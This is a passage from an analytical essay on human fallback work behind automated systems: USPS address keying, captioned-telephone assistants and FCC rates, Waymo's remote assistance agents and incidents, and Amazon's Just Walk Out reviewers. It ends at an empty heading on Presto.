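Between the peak and 2015, staff fell to a twentieth while images fell to a little over a tenth. Faster typing explains little of that gap. In the early years, keyers had to walk to a terminal assigned to one city, so a keyer could be idle while work piled up for another city. The Salt Lake City center later pooled its images, so any keyer could take the next one, wherever in the country it came from. Much of the early work was also part-time, so the peak headcount overstates the hours worked. From 2015 to 2025, staff and images both fell by roughly half.

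### Causes of the decline

Better machine reading was probably the largest cause. USPS machines could read fewer than half of the addresses they processed in the 1990s and about 99% by 2024. The financial incentive to improve them was large, since keying 19 billion images a year would have cost about $535 million at the 1994–95 cost per image. The 1999 contract to upgrade the second-stage readers was worth at most $153.8 million, so it would have paid for itself by removing about 5.5 billion images from keying, less than a third of one year's work. The contract also rewarded the supplier for reducing errors, which discouraged it from lowering the threshold for accepting a reading.

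Developers used the keyers' answers to improve the reading software, and Batin told The Postal Record that the center had also tagged images for artificial intelligence.

The 99% figure is too coarse to show much of the later progress. The Salt Lake Tribune reported it for letters in 2016, and USPS was still using it in 2024, after the number of images sent to people had fallen by more than half. Unread shares of 1.4% and 0.6% both round to a reading rate of 99%, though the first sends more than twice as many images to people. The rate also depends on where USPS measures it. Postal Times' *When the USPS can’t decipher bad handwriting* reports that about 75,000 of some three million letters a day, or 2.5%, need re-examination at the Salt Lake City sorting plant. None of these figures measures how often machines misread an address without flagging it, so they can't establish how much of the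 decline came without an increase in such errors.

People also write fewer addresses by hand. USPS names this as a cause alongside better technology but does not say how much each contributed, and we can't work it out from the published reading rates. If the unread share fell from one half to one hundredth, the number of images should have fallen 50-fold even with no change in the mail, but it fell only about 19-fold. This is partly because USPS still sorted some unreadable mail by hand in the 1990s, so those letters never became images for keyers, and partly because the remaining center now handles other kinds of work. The total volume of mail and packages is also still shrinking. It fell by 3.3% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to USPS (2026).

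The number of centers fell faster than the amount of work because USPS consolidated them. An average center handled about 345 million images in 1997. The two billion images of 2015 would have filled almost six centers of that size, but USPS sent them all to one. When Wichita closed, some of its work moved to Salt Lake City, and APWU, the postal workers' union, lists a 2013 agreement covering the transfer. Consolidation brought savings but also a new risk. USPS OIG's *Access Controls Over Mail Imaging Systems* (2016) reports more than 270 processing plants nationwide, and Batin told the Tribune that her center was "a single point of failure" for all of them.

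After unions challenged the use of contractors, USPS put further centers on hold from late 1992 until 1994, resuming once it had agreed to use its own employees. Most centers therefore opened only a few years before machines rapidly improved at reading handwriting. The agreement let USPS fill up to 70% of the hours with transitional employees, who had lower pay and limited benefits, which probably made closures easier. At the center in WRAL's report, officials did not count the people being laid off as full-time employees, while more than 50 regular postal workers moved to other facilities. Using its own employees cost USPS about 6% more than using contractors in 1994–95, too small a difference to have decided how long the centers lasted.

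### What kept the last center open

The simplest reason is the volume of mail. Only about 1% of letters needed human help, but together with packages and other mail, they produced two billion images for people to read in 2015. Packages were harder for the machines, which could read only about 80% of them at the time.

The remaining keying also costs little compared with what USPS has already saved. At the 1994–95 cost per image, keying one billion images a year would cost about $28 million. The actual cost is higher because wages have risen, but a new reader that eliminated all the remaining keying would save far less than the upgrades of the late 1990s could.

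As other centers closed, the center also took over their change-of-address mail and addresses from less familiar places. It now processes customs declarations and has helped with efforts to catch unpaid postage. Bullock credited its survival to managers who "were able to make changes". Some of the added work is ordinary data entry, which USPS might give to people even if no machine had failed at it, so the staff of 730 is an upper limit on the number of people working as a fallback for address readers.

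Truly incomplete addresses bear most directly on the dispute over ambiguity, but they probably account for few of the jobs. Keyers see the same picture as the machine and take about four seconds per image, a pace they could not keep up if most images lacked the information needed to choose an address. The Postal Record describes envelopes with the city above the street, and printed labels on which a house number or a ZIP code breaks across two lines. These inputs are difficult rather than ambiguous, because the full address is on the envelope, and better software should continue to reduce their number.

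Other envelopes don't have enough information to identify an address, such as one that a child has addressed to "Grandma". Another was addressed to the yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore. It had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the local post office, hoping someone there would recognize the description. A machine that could read the ZIP code could also send the letter there, but someone who knew the street would still have to find the house.

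## Captions for telephone calls

Between July 2021 and December 2023, the share of captioned telephone minutes in the United States that involved a human captioner fell from about 85% to 15%. Postal keyers lost most of their work much more slowly, over nearly three decades.

Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service (IP CTS) is for people who can speak but have difficulty hearing over the phone. They listen to the other person while reading captions of what that person says. The service is free to them. Phone companies must pay a percentage of their revenue into a fund, which pays captioning companies by the minute at rates set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator.

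### How assistants caption a call

Before 2020, a human communications assistant helped caption every call. According to the FCC's *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024), the assistant usually repeated the other party's words into a speech-recognition program, a method called revoicing. The program was trained on the assistant's voice, so it transcribed that voice more accurately than a stranger's, and the assistant had a limited chance to correct the text. Some assistants are stenographers, who type the captions without speech recognition. Others monitor and correct captions that a program makes directly from the call.

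Only this last group clearly fits the definition of a human fallback, because revoicers and stenographers do part of the captioning themselves. The FCC counts them all as "assisted", so the assisted share is an upper limit on the share of fallback work.

A captioning assistant stays on the line even when the other person is speaking clearly enough for a program to caption alone, whereas a postal keyer sees only what the machines fail to read. It might be cheaper to have one assistant monitor several calls and step in when the program does poorly, but the FCC's payment rules discourage that. A provider that uses an assistant for part of a call can collect the assisted rate for those minutes, but only if the assistant isn't monitoring any other calls.

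Some speech is ambiguous no matter who captions it. "Ms Reid" and "Ms Reed" sound the same, so neither a program nor a human assistant can tell which to write. But the speaker knows the spelling and, unlike the sender of a letter, is still on the line, so the user can ask and find out in a few seconds.

Misheard words are a bigger problem. If the captions show "fifteen" when the other person said "fifty", the user has no reason to ask them to repeat it, unless the user hears the word correctly or the number makes no sense. Human assistants who correct automatic captions are supposed to catch these silent errors.

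### The shift to automatic captions

The FCC allowed providers to caption calls without a human assistant in 2018. Its *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018) argues that automatic captions appear sooner after the words are spoken, cost much less and give callers more privacy. They also keep working when severe weather threatens a call center. The FCC judged that accuracy had improved enough to make them a viable alternative, but did not require anyone to use them.

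It also had a financial reason to welcome them, because captioned minutes had grown from about 29 million in 2011 to 362 million in 2017 while the revenue that supported the fund was shrinking.

About 15% of minutes were captioned fully automatically in July 2021. That share averaged 43.5% in 2022 and 74.6% in 2023, and had reached 85% by December 2023. Providers projected an average of 84.5% for 2024, so they seem to have expected the shift to level off with assistants still involved in about 15% of minutes.

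The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2025) budgeted about $787 million for captions in the year from July 2025. Neither that order nor the next year's separates automatic from assisted minutes, but the budget allows a rough estimate of the assisted minutes. If the automatic share was still 85%, the fund would pay an average of about $1.13 a minute, and the budget would cover about 700 million minutes. Assistants would have worked on about 105 million of those, roughly 70% fewer than in 2017, when they worked on all 362 million. The assisted share would have fallen further, by 85%, because the service almost doubled in size.

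### What providers earned

From July 2021, the fund paid $1.30 a minute for captions, with or without an assistant. In 2023 providers reported average costs of about $0.60 a minute for automatic captions and $1.04 for assisted ones, which left them with 70 cents on an automatic minute and 26 cents on an assisted one. A provider therefore made $4.40 more on a ten-minute call by leaving the assistant out. For 2024, providers projected costs of $0.65 and $1.32. At the $1.30 rate, they would have lost two cents on every assisted minute.

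The provider saved the whole cost of the assistant, while most of the harm from a wrong caption fell on the user. Users could switch providers, but only if they noticed the errors. USPS had more reason to be careful with its address readers, because it had to deal with the misdirected mail itself.

In 2024 the FCC decided to pay different rates for the two kinds of captions. Its main reasons were that the fund was paying far too much for automatic captions and that the single rate encouraged providers to limit the use of assistants even when a user would prefer one. Several parties wanted the FCC to settle on measures of caption quality before it changed the rates. The FCC answered that it did not need such measures to see that $1.30 was too high for automatic captions. It also rejected a warning that a lower rate would discourage innovation, because the expert who gave the warning had offered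 no evidence.

The FCC's June 2026 order, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services*, sets the current rates. For 2026–27, the fund pays the supplement when the assistant earns at least $18.38 an hour.

| Year from July | Automatic, per minute | Assisted, per minute | Supplement for assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | $1.30 | $1.30 | none |
| 2024 | $1.17 | $1.35 | $0.21 |
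| 2025 | $1.05 | $1.40 | $0.22 |
| 2026 | $0.95 | $1.45 | $0.23 |

The new rates remove most of the old incentive if costs have not changed much. For 2025–26, the FCC expected about 70% of assisted minutes to qualify for the supplement. If the same share qualifies in 2026–27, and costs match the providers' projections for 2024, providers will keep about 30 cents on an automatic minute and 29 cents on an assisted one. At the actual costs of 2023, they would keep 35 cents on an automatic minute and 57 cents on an assisted one. But assisted captions could become less profitable if wages rise faster than the rate, or if a call center's fixed costs are spread over fewer assisted minutes.

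### Equal quality or lower cost

Did automatic captions take over because they were as good, or because providers earned more from them? There is some evidence for both explanations.

The FCC's January 2026 notice of proposed rules, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services*, stated that automatic captions "frequently approach or surpass the accuracy of human captioning". The FCC's testing lab has generally found that automatic captions match or beat the providers' overall results for speed or accuracy. Users have also increasingly picked automatic captions when offered a choice. They weren't doing so to save money, since the service is free to them either way, but they may have been choosing speed or privacy over accuracy. Hearing loss also makes it hard for them to check captions against what was said.

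The best evidence that incentives mattered is a comparison between providers. In December 2023, some providers let users choose between automatic and assisted captions, and others chose for them. The FCC found that assisted captions made up a substantially larger share where users could choose. Part of the difference may arise because people who want an assistant sign up with providers that offer one. Still, if users had seen no advantage in assistants, giving them a choice should have made little difference.

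Accuracy also varies between voices. The FCC cites research suggesting that speech recognition may be biased in how accurately it transcribes different people, and that assistants may improve a substantial portion of calls. Average error rates can hide these differences. Suppose a program gets 4% of words wrong for nine-tenths of speakers and 14% wrong for the rest, while an assistant gets 6% wrong for everyone. The program's average is better, at 5%, but its error rate for one speaker in ten is more than twice the assistant's. Because the captions show the other party's words, a user whose closest relative is among those speakers would have poor captions on most of the calls that matter to them.

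Better measurements could settle much of this, but the FCC has been working on them for years. It proposed measures of caption quality in 2020. In 2023 MITRE, a non-profit research organization, set up a working group of providers, academics and user representatives. Its June 2024 report recommended testing accuracy, delay, punctuation, formatting, and whether captions convey sounds other than speech. It concluded that no single measure reflects quality for every user and left the thresholds for acceptable captions to further research. The January 2026 notice still describes the standards as under development.

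Most likely, better speech recognition made the switch possible and the flat rate pushed it further than users would have chosen. Users would have abandoned a program that produced gibberish, however much it earned per minute. But the 85% figure is not necessarily the share of calls on which an assistant would have added nothing. The rates since 2024, which make assistants less unprofitable, offer a partial test. If the assisted share recovers, money was probably a large part of the reason for the fall.

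In May 2024, accessibility organizations asked the FCC to stop letting providers rely entirely on automatic captions. They wanted every user to be able to switch to a human assistant at any point in a call. This would help when captions make no sense, but it would help less with a plausible error, such as a mistaken "fifteen", because the user may not notice it.

### Video relay and text relay

The same fund still pays for people to interpret between American Sign Language and speech. In video relay, a deaf caller signs over video to an interpreter, who speaks the message to the hearing person and signs the reply. For 2026–27, the fund pays small providers $8.61 a minute. It pays larger ones $6.96 a minute for the first million minutes each month and $4.35 after that. The FCC budgeted about $661 million for video relay in 2025–26, not much less than for captions, but even at the lowest rate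 this would pay for fewer than 160 million minutes.

Cost alone does not decide where people stay. Software has replaced captioning assistants before interpreters, even though each minute of an interpreter's work costs several times as much and new interpreters are harder to find, since the job requires highly trained signers. An automatic interpreter would have to follow hands, face and body on video and translate between two languages with different grammars, while a captioning program only has to write down the words it hears. The FCC also requires video relay interpreters to be qualified, and it has set no rate for automatic interpreting, so a provider that replaced its interpreters would have no rate under which to bill.

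For video relay, the FCC proposes automatic captions alongside the interpreter. They would show the deaf caller what the interpreter is saying aloud, which would help the caller catch the interpreter's errors. The FCC also asks whether captions of the hearing person's speech would help, and whether reading English while watching signs might confuse people.

Text relay, which the FCC calls IP Relay, has moved further than captioning from human assistants to automation. The user types, the hearing person hears the message read aloud, and the reply comes back as text. A human assistant used to do both conversions. In late 2024, the FCC certified two companies, InnoCaption and Nagish, to do them automatically, and by January 2026 T-Mobile was the only provider with human assistants.

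In its January notice, the FCC asked whether it should keep assisted text relay from disappearing, perhaps by requiring every provider to offer a human assistant. It also asked whether text relay needs a stricter accuracy standard than captions. Most caption users can hear some of the call and check the captions against what they hear, but most text relay users have only the text.

The fund pays the same rate for text relay whether a person or a program does the work, as it did for captions until 2024. For 2026–27, that rate is $2.27 a minute, compared with $0.95 for automatic captions. Automatic text relay uses the same speech-recognition engines as automatic captions. It also has to turn the user's typing into speech, but that is unlikely to account for the $1.32 difference. InnoCaption suggested that the FCC consider separate rates for automatic and assisted text relay. In its June 2026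 order, the FCC did not take up the suggestion and extended the single rate for another year.

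## Waymo's remote assistance for driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, pays people to answer questions from its cars. Their job is closer to a pure fallback than a captioning assistant's, because they normally do nothing on a trip unless the car sends a question. They also have less time than a postal keyer, because the car is usually in traffic, whereas a letter can wait at the plant.

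In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance workers. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, replied with a letter that describes the job in some detail.

### From question to answer

A Waymo car contacts a human agent when it meets what the company calls an ambiguous situation, in which more context might help. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available agent Waymo has certified for that kind of question. The agent may simply check whether the cabin is empty or clean or, in harder cases, suggest a path around an obstacle.

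The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an agent. Waymo says the car resolves "a vast majority" of requests itself before an agent answers. Otherwise, an agent answers in a few seconds on average. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent in the United States, and about 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. Most of the delay must therefore come from assigning the request and from the agent reading it and replying.

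The car can follow the agent's advice, delay acting on it or reject it. In one example Waymo published, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, the agent suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so. After handling a request, an agent returns to a pool and takes the next one, which can come from any car.

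A more senior group, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, talks to police and riders, and arranges towing. Better perception would reduce this work only by preventing incidents.

### Seventy agents and an unpublished request rate

About 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, half in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. They supported more than 3,000 vehicles, which each week provided over 400,000 paid trips and drove over four million miles. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, and less than two minutes of agents' paid time per trip. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 full-time workers, before allowing for holidays or illness.

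If each agent deals with one car at a time, at most 70 of the 3,000 cars can have a person's attention at once. The share is higher among the cars on the road, but still too low for people in an office to be secretly driving the whole fleet.

The figures do not include how often cars request help. Waymo wrote that improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expected this to continue, but it gave no number. It also wrote that requests do not grow one-for-one with miles, which suggests that the total may still be growing, but more slowly than mileage.

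*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Markey's staff argued that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo answered that the raw number of requests is not material because most of them end without any advice. That is a fair objection to a raw count, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would have addressed the objection. The company called the data a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors.

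Without either figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in requests per mile comes from better driving. The cars sometimes request help when they could safely continue, so Waymo could lower the rate without improving their driving by having them request help less readily.

### When nobody answers

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, explains that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, give a truck context in situations such as an unusual road closure. The truck acts on their suggestions only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, it is supposed to carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway.

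Response time matters less once a truck has stopped safely, but someone still has to get it moving again, or the freight will be late. That person does more to keep deliveries on time than to protect other road users. An operator could therefore manage with fewer staff and longer waits, though it would probably still need some staff. Aurora runs 12-hour day and night shifts to support its trucks around the clock.

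Tesla, which has run a driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, gives its remote operators more control than Waymo does. They can change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards or, as a last resort, drive it.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Direct control of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | answer questions, suggest paths | can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph; unused outside training as of February 2026 |
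| Aurora | give information and advice | none |
| Tesla | give advice, change the path, nudge the car | can take over at 2 mph or less and drive at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | assess the scene, suggest paths | none |

Tesla allows direct control so that staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Remote driving therefore shifts some human work from the roadside to a desk.

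Remote driving also makes the connection more important. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 meters at 10 mph and almost nine at 65 mph, which is a good reason for a low speed limit. No research or federal standard establishes what delay is dangerous when staff only give advice. Tesla and Aurora did not give Markey any delay figures.

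### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but some first sent a request to a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and returned them to depots in waves.

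A small excess of requests can produce long delays. Suppose ten agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour there are 300 cars in it, and the next one to ask waits 15 minutes for an answer that normally takes seconds. An operator that plans its staffing around the average request rate will be caught out whenever one event confuses many cars together. (Cars that resolve their own questions would shorten this queue, but Waymo has not published how many did so during the power cut.)

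Bryant Walker Smith, a scholar of automated-driving law, considered several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected everything the agents suggested. Or the company might have been poor at sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle, a weakness Smith had seen elsewhere in the industry. Waymo's account of a backlog fits this last explanation best, though it does not show whether better sorting would have been enough. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. The order of the answers then matters, because a car at the back of a line can't use its answer until the car at the front has moved.

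One way to prevent a repeat is to have more agents on call, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Another is to limit the number of cars in service. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This keeps demand within what the staff can handle, but it means fewer rides when the city may need them.

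Waymo chose mainly to make the cars less dependent on the agents. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and said after the power cut that it was "refining" them to suit its current scale. It also began sending cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively".

The outage information is an improvement because the cars had all been sending requests about the same event. Once the fleet has data showing that a district has lost power, a dark signal there is much less ambiguous, and agents don't have to explain it hundreds of times. An agent looking at one intersection might still see something else, such as a police officer directing traffic, so the outage data does not replace every check.

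Dropping a check is different because the car then acts with the same information as before, but it can still be the right choice. In the earlier worked example, acting becomes better than asking once the penalty for asking rises from 2 to more than 7. Several minutes' delay in a busy intersection could easily exceed that. Whether Waymo set the new threshold well depends on how often agents used to answer that it was not safe to go, which the company has not disclosed.

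### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

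The car stopped, detected its uncertainty and asked a clear question before acting, as supporters of clarifying questions would want. The input was difficult for the car but not truly ambiguous, since it was daylight, the weather was clear, and the lights and stop arms showed what drivers had to do. A person should have been able to answer correctly, and human fallbacks are supposed to be most useful in such cases.

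Five human drivers also wrongly passed the bus. Before the agent replied, three passed in the lane beside it and one passed in the opposite direction. The fifth followed the Waymo car. The earlier traffic may have made the scene look normal to the agent, but this is speculation, because NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer.

Markey's staff suggested that the agent might not have had a US driver's license, or might have received outdated information over a slow connection. The license explanation now looks unlikely, because the agent was in Novi, Michigan, and the Waymo agents who hold foreign licenses work in the Philippines. A slow connection is also a poor explanation, because the typical delay to a US center is about 150 milliseconds and the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question.

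The case also shows a limit to Waymo's assurance that its cars can reject bad advice. A car can check an agent's suggested path for cyclists and other obstacles, but it can't check an answer about a school bus in the same way, because it requested help only because its own reading was uncertain.

The car can still weigh the agent's answer against its own reading. If the car puts a 70% probability on the bus's signals being active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a "No" lowers that probability to about 2%. The wrong answer would have left the car at even odds only if it had been 99% sure before asking.

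Even a 2.3% chance of passing a bus that is loading children may be too high. If doing so has a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 23. If a second agent also answered "No", the expected loss would fall to about 0.2, assuming the two agents' mistakes are independent. They would be less independent if both agents looked at the same unclear picture. When one mistake is so much more harmful than the other, asking two agents or waiting until the bus leaves could be worth the delay.

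As of September 2026, the NTSB's findings were preliminary and did not include a probable cause. Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, predicted in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months.

Some school-bus incidents had causes other than human error. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo attributed the problem to its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles that December to update it. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents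 happened after Waymo said it had updated all the affected vehicles. There is no public count of how many of those cars consulted an agent first.

St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that schools in Austin have recorded 19 school-bus violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a citation requires somebody to notice the violation. Koopman points out that Austin's school buses carry enforcement cameras, while the reports from Atlanta depend on people seeing the violations happen. Atlanta's count is therefore probably less complete.

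### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and had to stop them twice in the following year because cars drove into closed lanes.

In the first group of incidents, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs in April 2026, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones on May 18. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to cars failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in one. Freeway rides began to return in late July.

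Eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between October 1 and November 6. In one, on November 5, three cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The same day, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

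California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling their operation there an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Popa (2026) explains in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the ban will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

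On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall for closed lanes still had no final remedy, so the cars were staying off freeways for now. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, then something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision occurred. A single image with no visible officer would be ambiguous, because the officer might have left or just be hidden. But the car had seen the officer moments earlier, so better use of its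 recent observations could resolve the ambiguity without human help. Waymo finished a software update for this problem on November 6, before it filed the recall.

The public record does not show whether the cars that entered closed lanes requested help first. Neither NHTSA's report on the spring incidents nor the press accounts of the November recalls contain information about requests before the cars entered. In some of these cases, an agent may have given bad advice, or a car may have requested help and driven on before the answer came.

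Still, given the causes Waymo gave for the spring incidents, some cars probably never requested remote assistance. A car that has not recognized a construction zone has no reason to request help with it, and a car that has detected the cones but is prioritizing another hazard might not request help either. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars in May, told ABC7 that it first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones," Slade said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*. Slade had the information the car needed, so even a question to him could have helped.

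Speed also makes it harder for the car to ask for help in time. At 60 mph a car travels about 130 meters in five seconds, so it could be well inside the closure before an agent replied. Waymo says remote assistance is not for avoiding collisions in real time. Slowing down at the first sign of a construction zone gives the car more time to work out the situation and an agent more time to answer, but only if the car notices the sign.

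The June remedy also included changes to enable "more Remote Assistance capability" after a car has entered a construction zone. Waymo thus gave people a larger role in these incidents while reporting fewer requests per mile overall. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that after the November pause, the company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The human fallback on freeways has therefore changed from an agent who waits for a question to a person who watches the road all the time.

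### The failures and the crash record

More agents would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they would not have corrected the answer in Austin unless Waymo had used them to give a second opinion. They also could not have helped a car on the freeway that did not request help. Unpredictable failures that a car does not notice are therefore a weak reason to expect the agents' jobs to last.

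Checking a random sample of trips would probably not have found the freeway problem either. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so the 11 incidents from October 1 to November 9 came to roughly one in every 260,000 trips. (The rate among freeway trips was higher, because many trips do not use freeways.) Reviewers checking a random 1% of trips would have had about a 90% chance of missing all 11. Searching for particular events, such as a car crossing a line of cones, would work much better, but reviewers would need to know which events to search for.

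Despite these incidents, Waymo's overall safety record is strong. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that firm conclusions are difficult because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of those miles.

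Crash statistics also leave out most of the failures described here, such as when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, blocks an intersection or drives through an empty part of a construction zone. Driverless cars can be safer than people overall while being worse at particular tasks. Koopman estimated that Waymo's rate of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times that of human drivers. The estimate is rough, but nothing in the crash record contradicts it.

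The record also cannot show how much the agents contribute to safety, because all those miles were driven by cars that could ask them for help, and Waymo has not published a comparison with cars that could not. If Waymo is right that the cars avoid collisions on their own and resolve most of their own questions, the agents probably keep many more cars from getting stranded than from crashing. How long their jobs last will then depend more on how much delay the company, its passengers and other drivers will tolerate than on the crash rate.

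## Cashierless shops, drive-through ordering and customer service

Amazon, Presto Automation and Klarna each tried to reduce human work in a consumer business, but none saw it decline steadily over a long period, as it did at the Postal Service. Amazon closed its cashierless shops, Presto ran short of money while people were still entering most of its orders, and Klarna cut back on staff and then began hiring again. In all three businesses the customer is nearby or online, so the system could often prompt them to clarify an ambiguous input.

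### Reviewing sales at Amazon

Amazon introduced Just Walk Out in 2016 so that shoppers could leave a store without paying at a checkout. Shoppers identify themselves at the entrance with a card, a phone app or a palm scan. Cameras and shelf sensors track what they take, and software works out the bill.

Shibu's *Amazon Is Trading Its 'Just Walk Out' AI Technology For 'Smart' Carts* cites a report by the news site The Information that a team in India reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon replied that employees reviewed only "a small minority" of visits, when the system could not determine what a shopper had taken. Both claims could be true if the software improved between 2022 and Amazon's reply in 2024, or if the 700 included recordings that people watched for another purpose.

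The most likely other purpose is labeling data. Labelers mark what happens in recordings, such as a hand taking a carton from a shelf, so that developers can train the software. Their work doesn't affect the shopper's bill. Reviewers check particular sales to get the bill right, so only they are a human fallback. The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024) reports that more than 1,000 people in India had jobs that included both labeling and review in mid-2022. Amazon disputed the number but acknowledged both tasks. Because the headcount covers both, it doesn't show how many people the fallback needed.

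When the story spread widely in April 2024, some versions said that staff in India followed shoppers live on camera. Amazon denied this, saying its staff "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". Wooden (2024), in *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, thought it more likely that people reviewed videos afterwards to check the billing. That kind of fallback is easy to staff because the shopper has already left and the bill can be sent later, whereas a Waymo agent has to answer in seconds.

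Even so, a review rate of 70% might save little labor. If a review takes three minutes and a cashier needs two minutes per sale, reviewers would spend 35 hours on every 1,000 sales, compared with 33 for cashiers. Amazon would then save money only because wages are lower in India. At 50 reviews per 1,000 sales, the reviewers' work would fall to two and a half hours.

Amazon could have designed the system to ask the shopper, who usually knows whether they took one yogurt or two. But a shopper who took two has a reason to say "one", because they would pay less. Asking at the exit would also bring back some of the waiting the system is supposed to remove.

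The Dash Cart, the smart cart Amazon chose for its larger stores, is a partial solution. It shows a running total as the shopper adds items, so the shopper can spot a mistake before paying. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, Amazon had put Just Walk Out in 47 of its Fresh grocery stores, where it was not well suited to the way people shop, and decided to replace it with carts in most of them. The change moved some of the checking from paid reviewers to customers.

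In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Go and Fresh stores. Most were due to shut by February 1, according to VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail*. Amazon said the stores had not yet achieved "the right economic model" for large-scale expansion. It still sells Just Walk Out to other businesses, which use it at more than 360 sites in five countries, up from 85 in September 2023. The system also runs in the breakrooms of more than 40 Amazon warehouses. The announcement does not mention reviewers, so it doesn't show whether the share of sales they check has fallen.

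That share could have fallen without any improvement in the software. Many of the remaining sites are in places such as hospital cafeterias and sports arenas, where shoppers buy a few things at a time. Suppose human reviewers check 60% of grocery trips and 10% of snack purchases, and each kind makes up half of all transactions. The overall review rate is then 35%, and it drops to 10% if Amazon stops handling grocery trips.

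### Presto's hidden order takers

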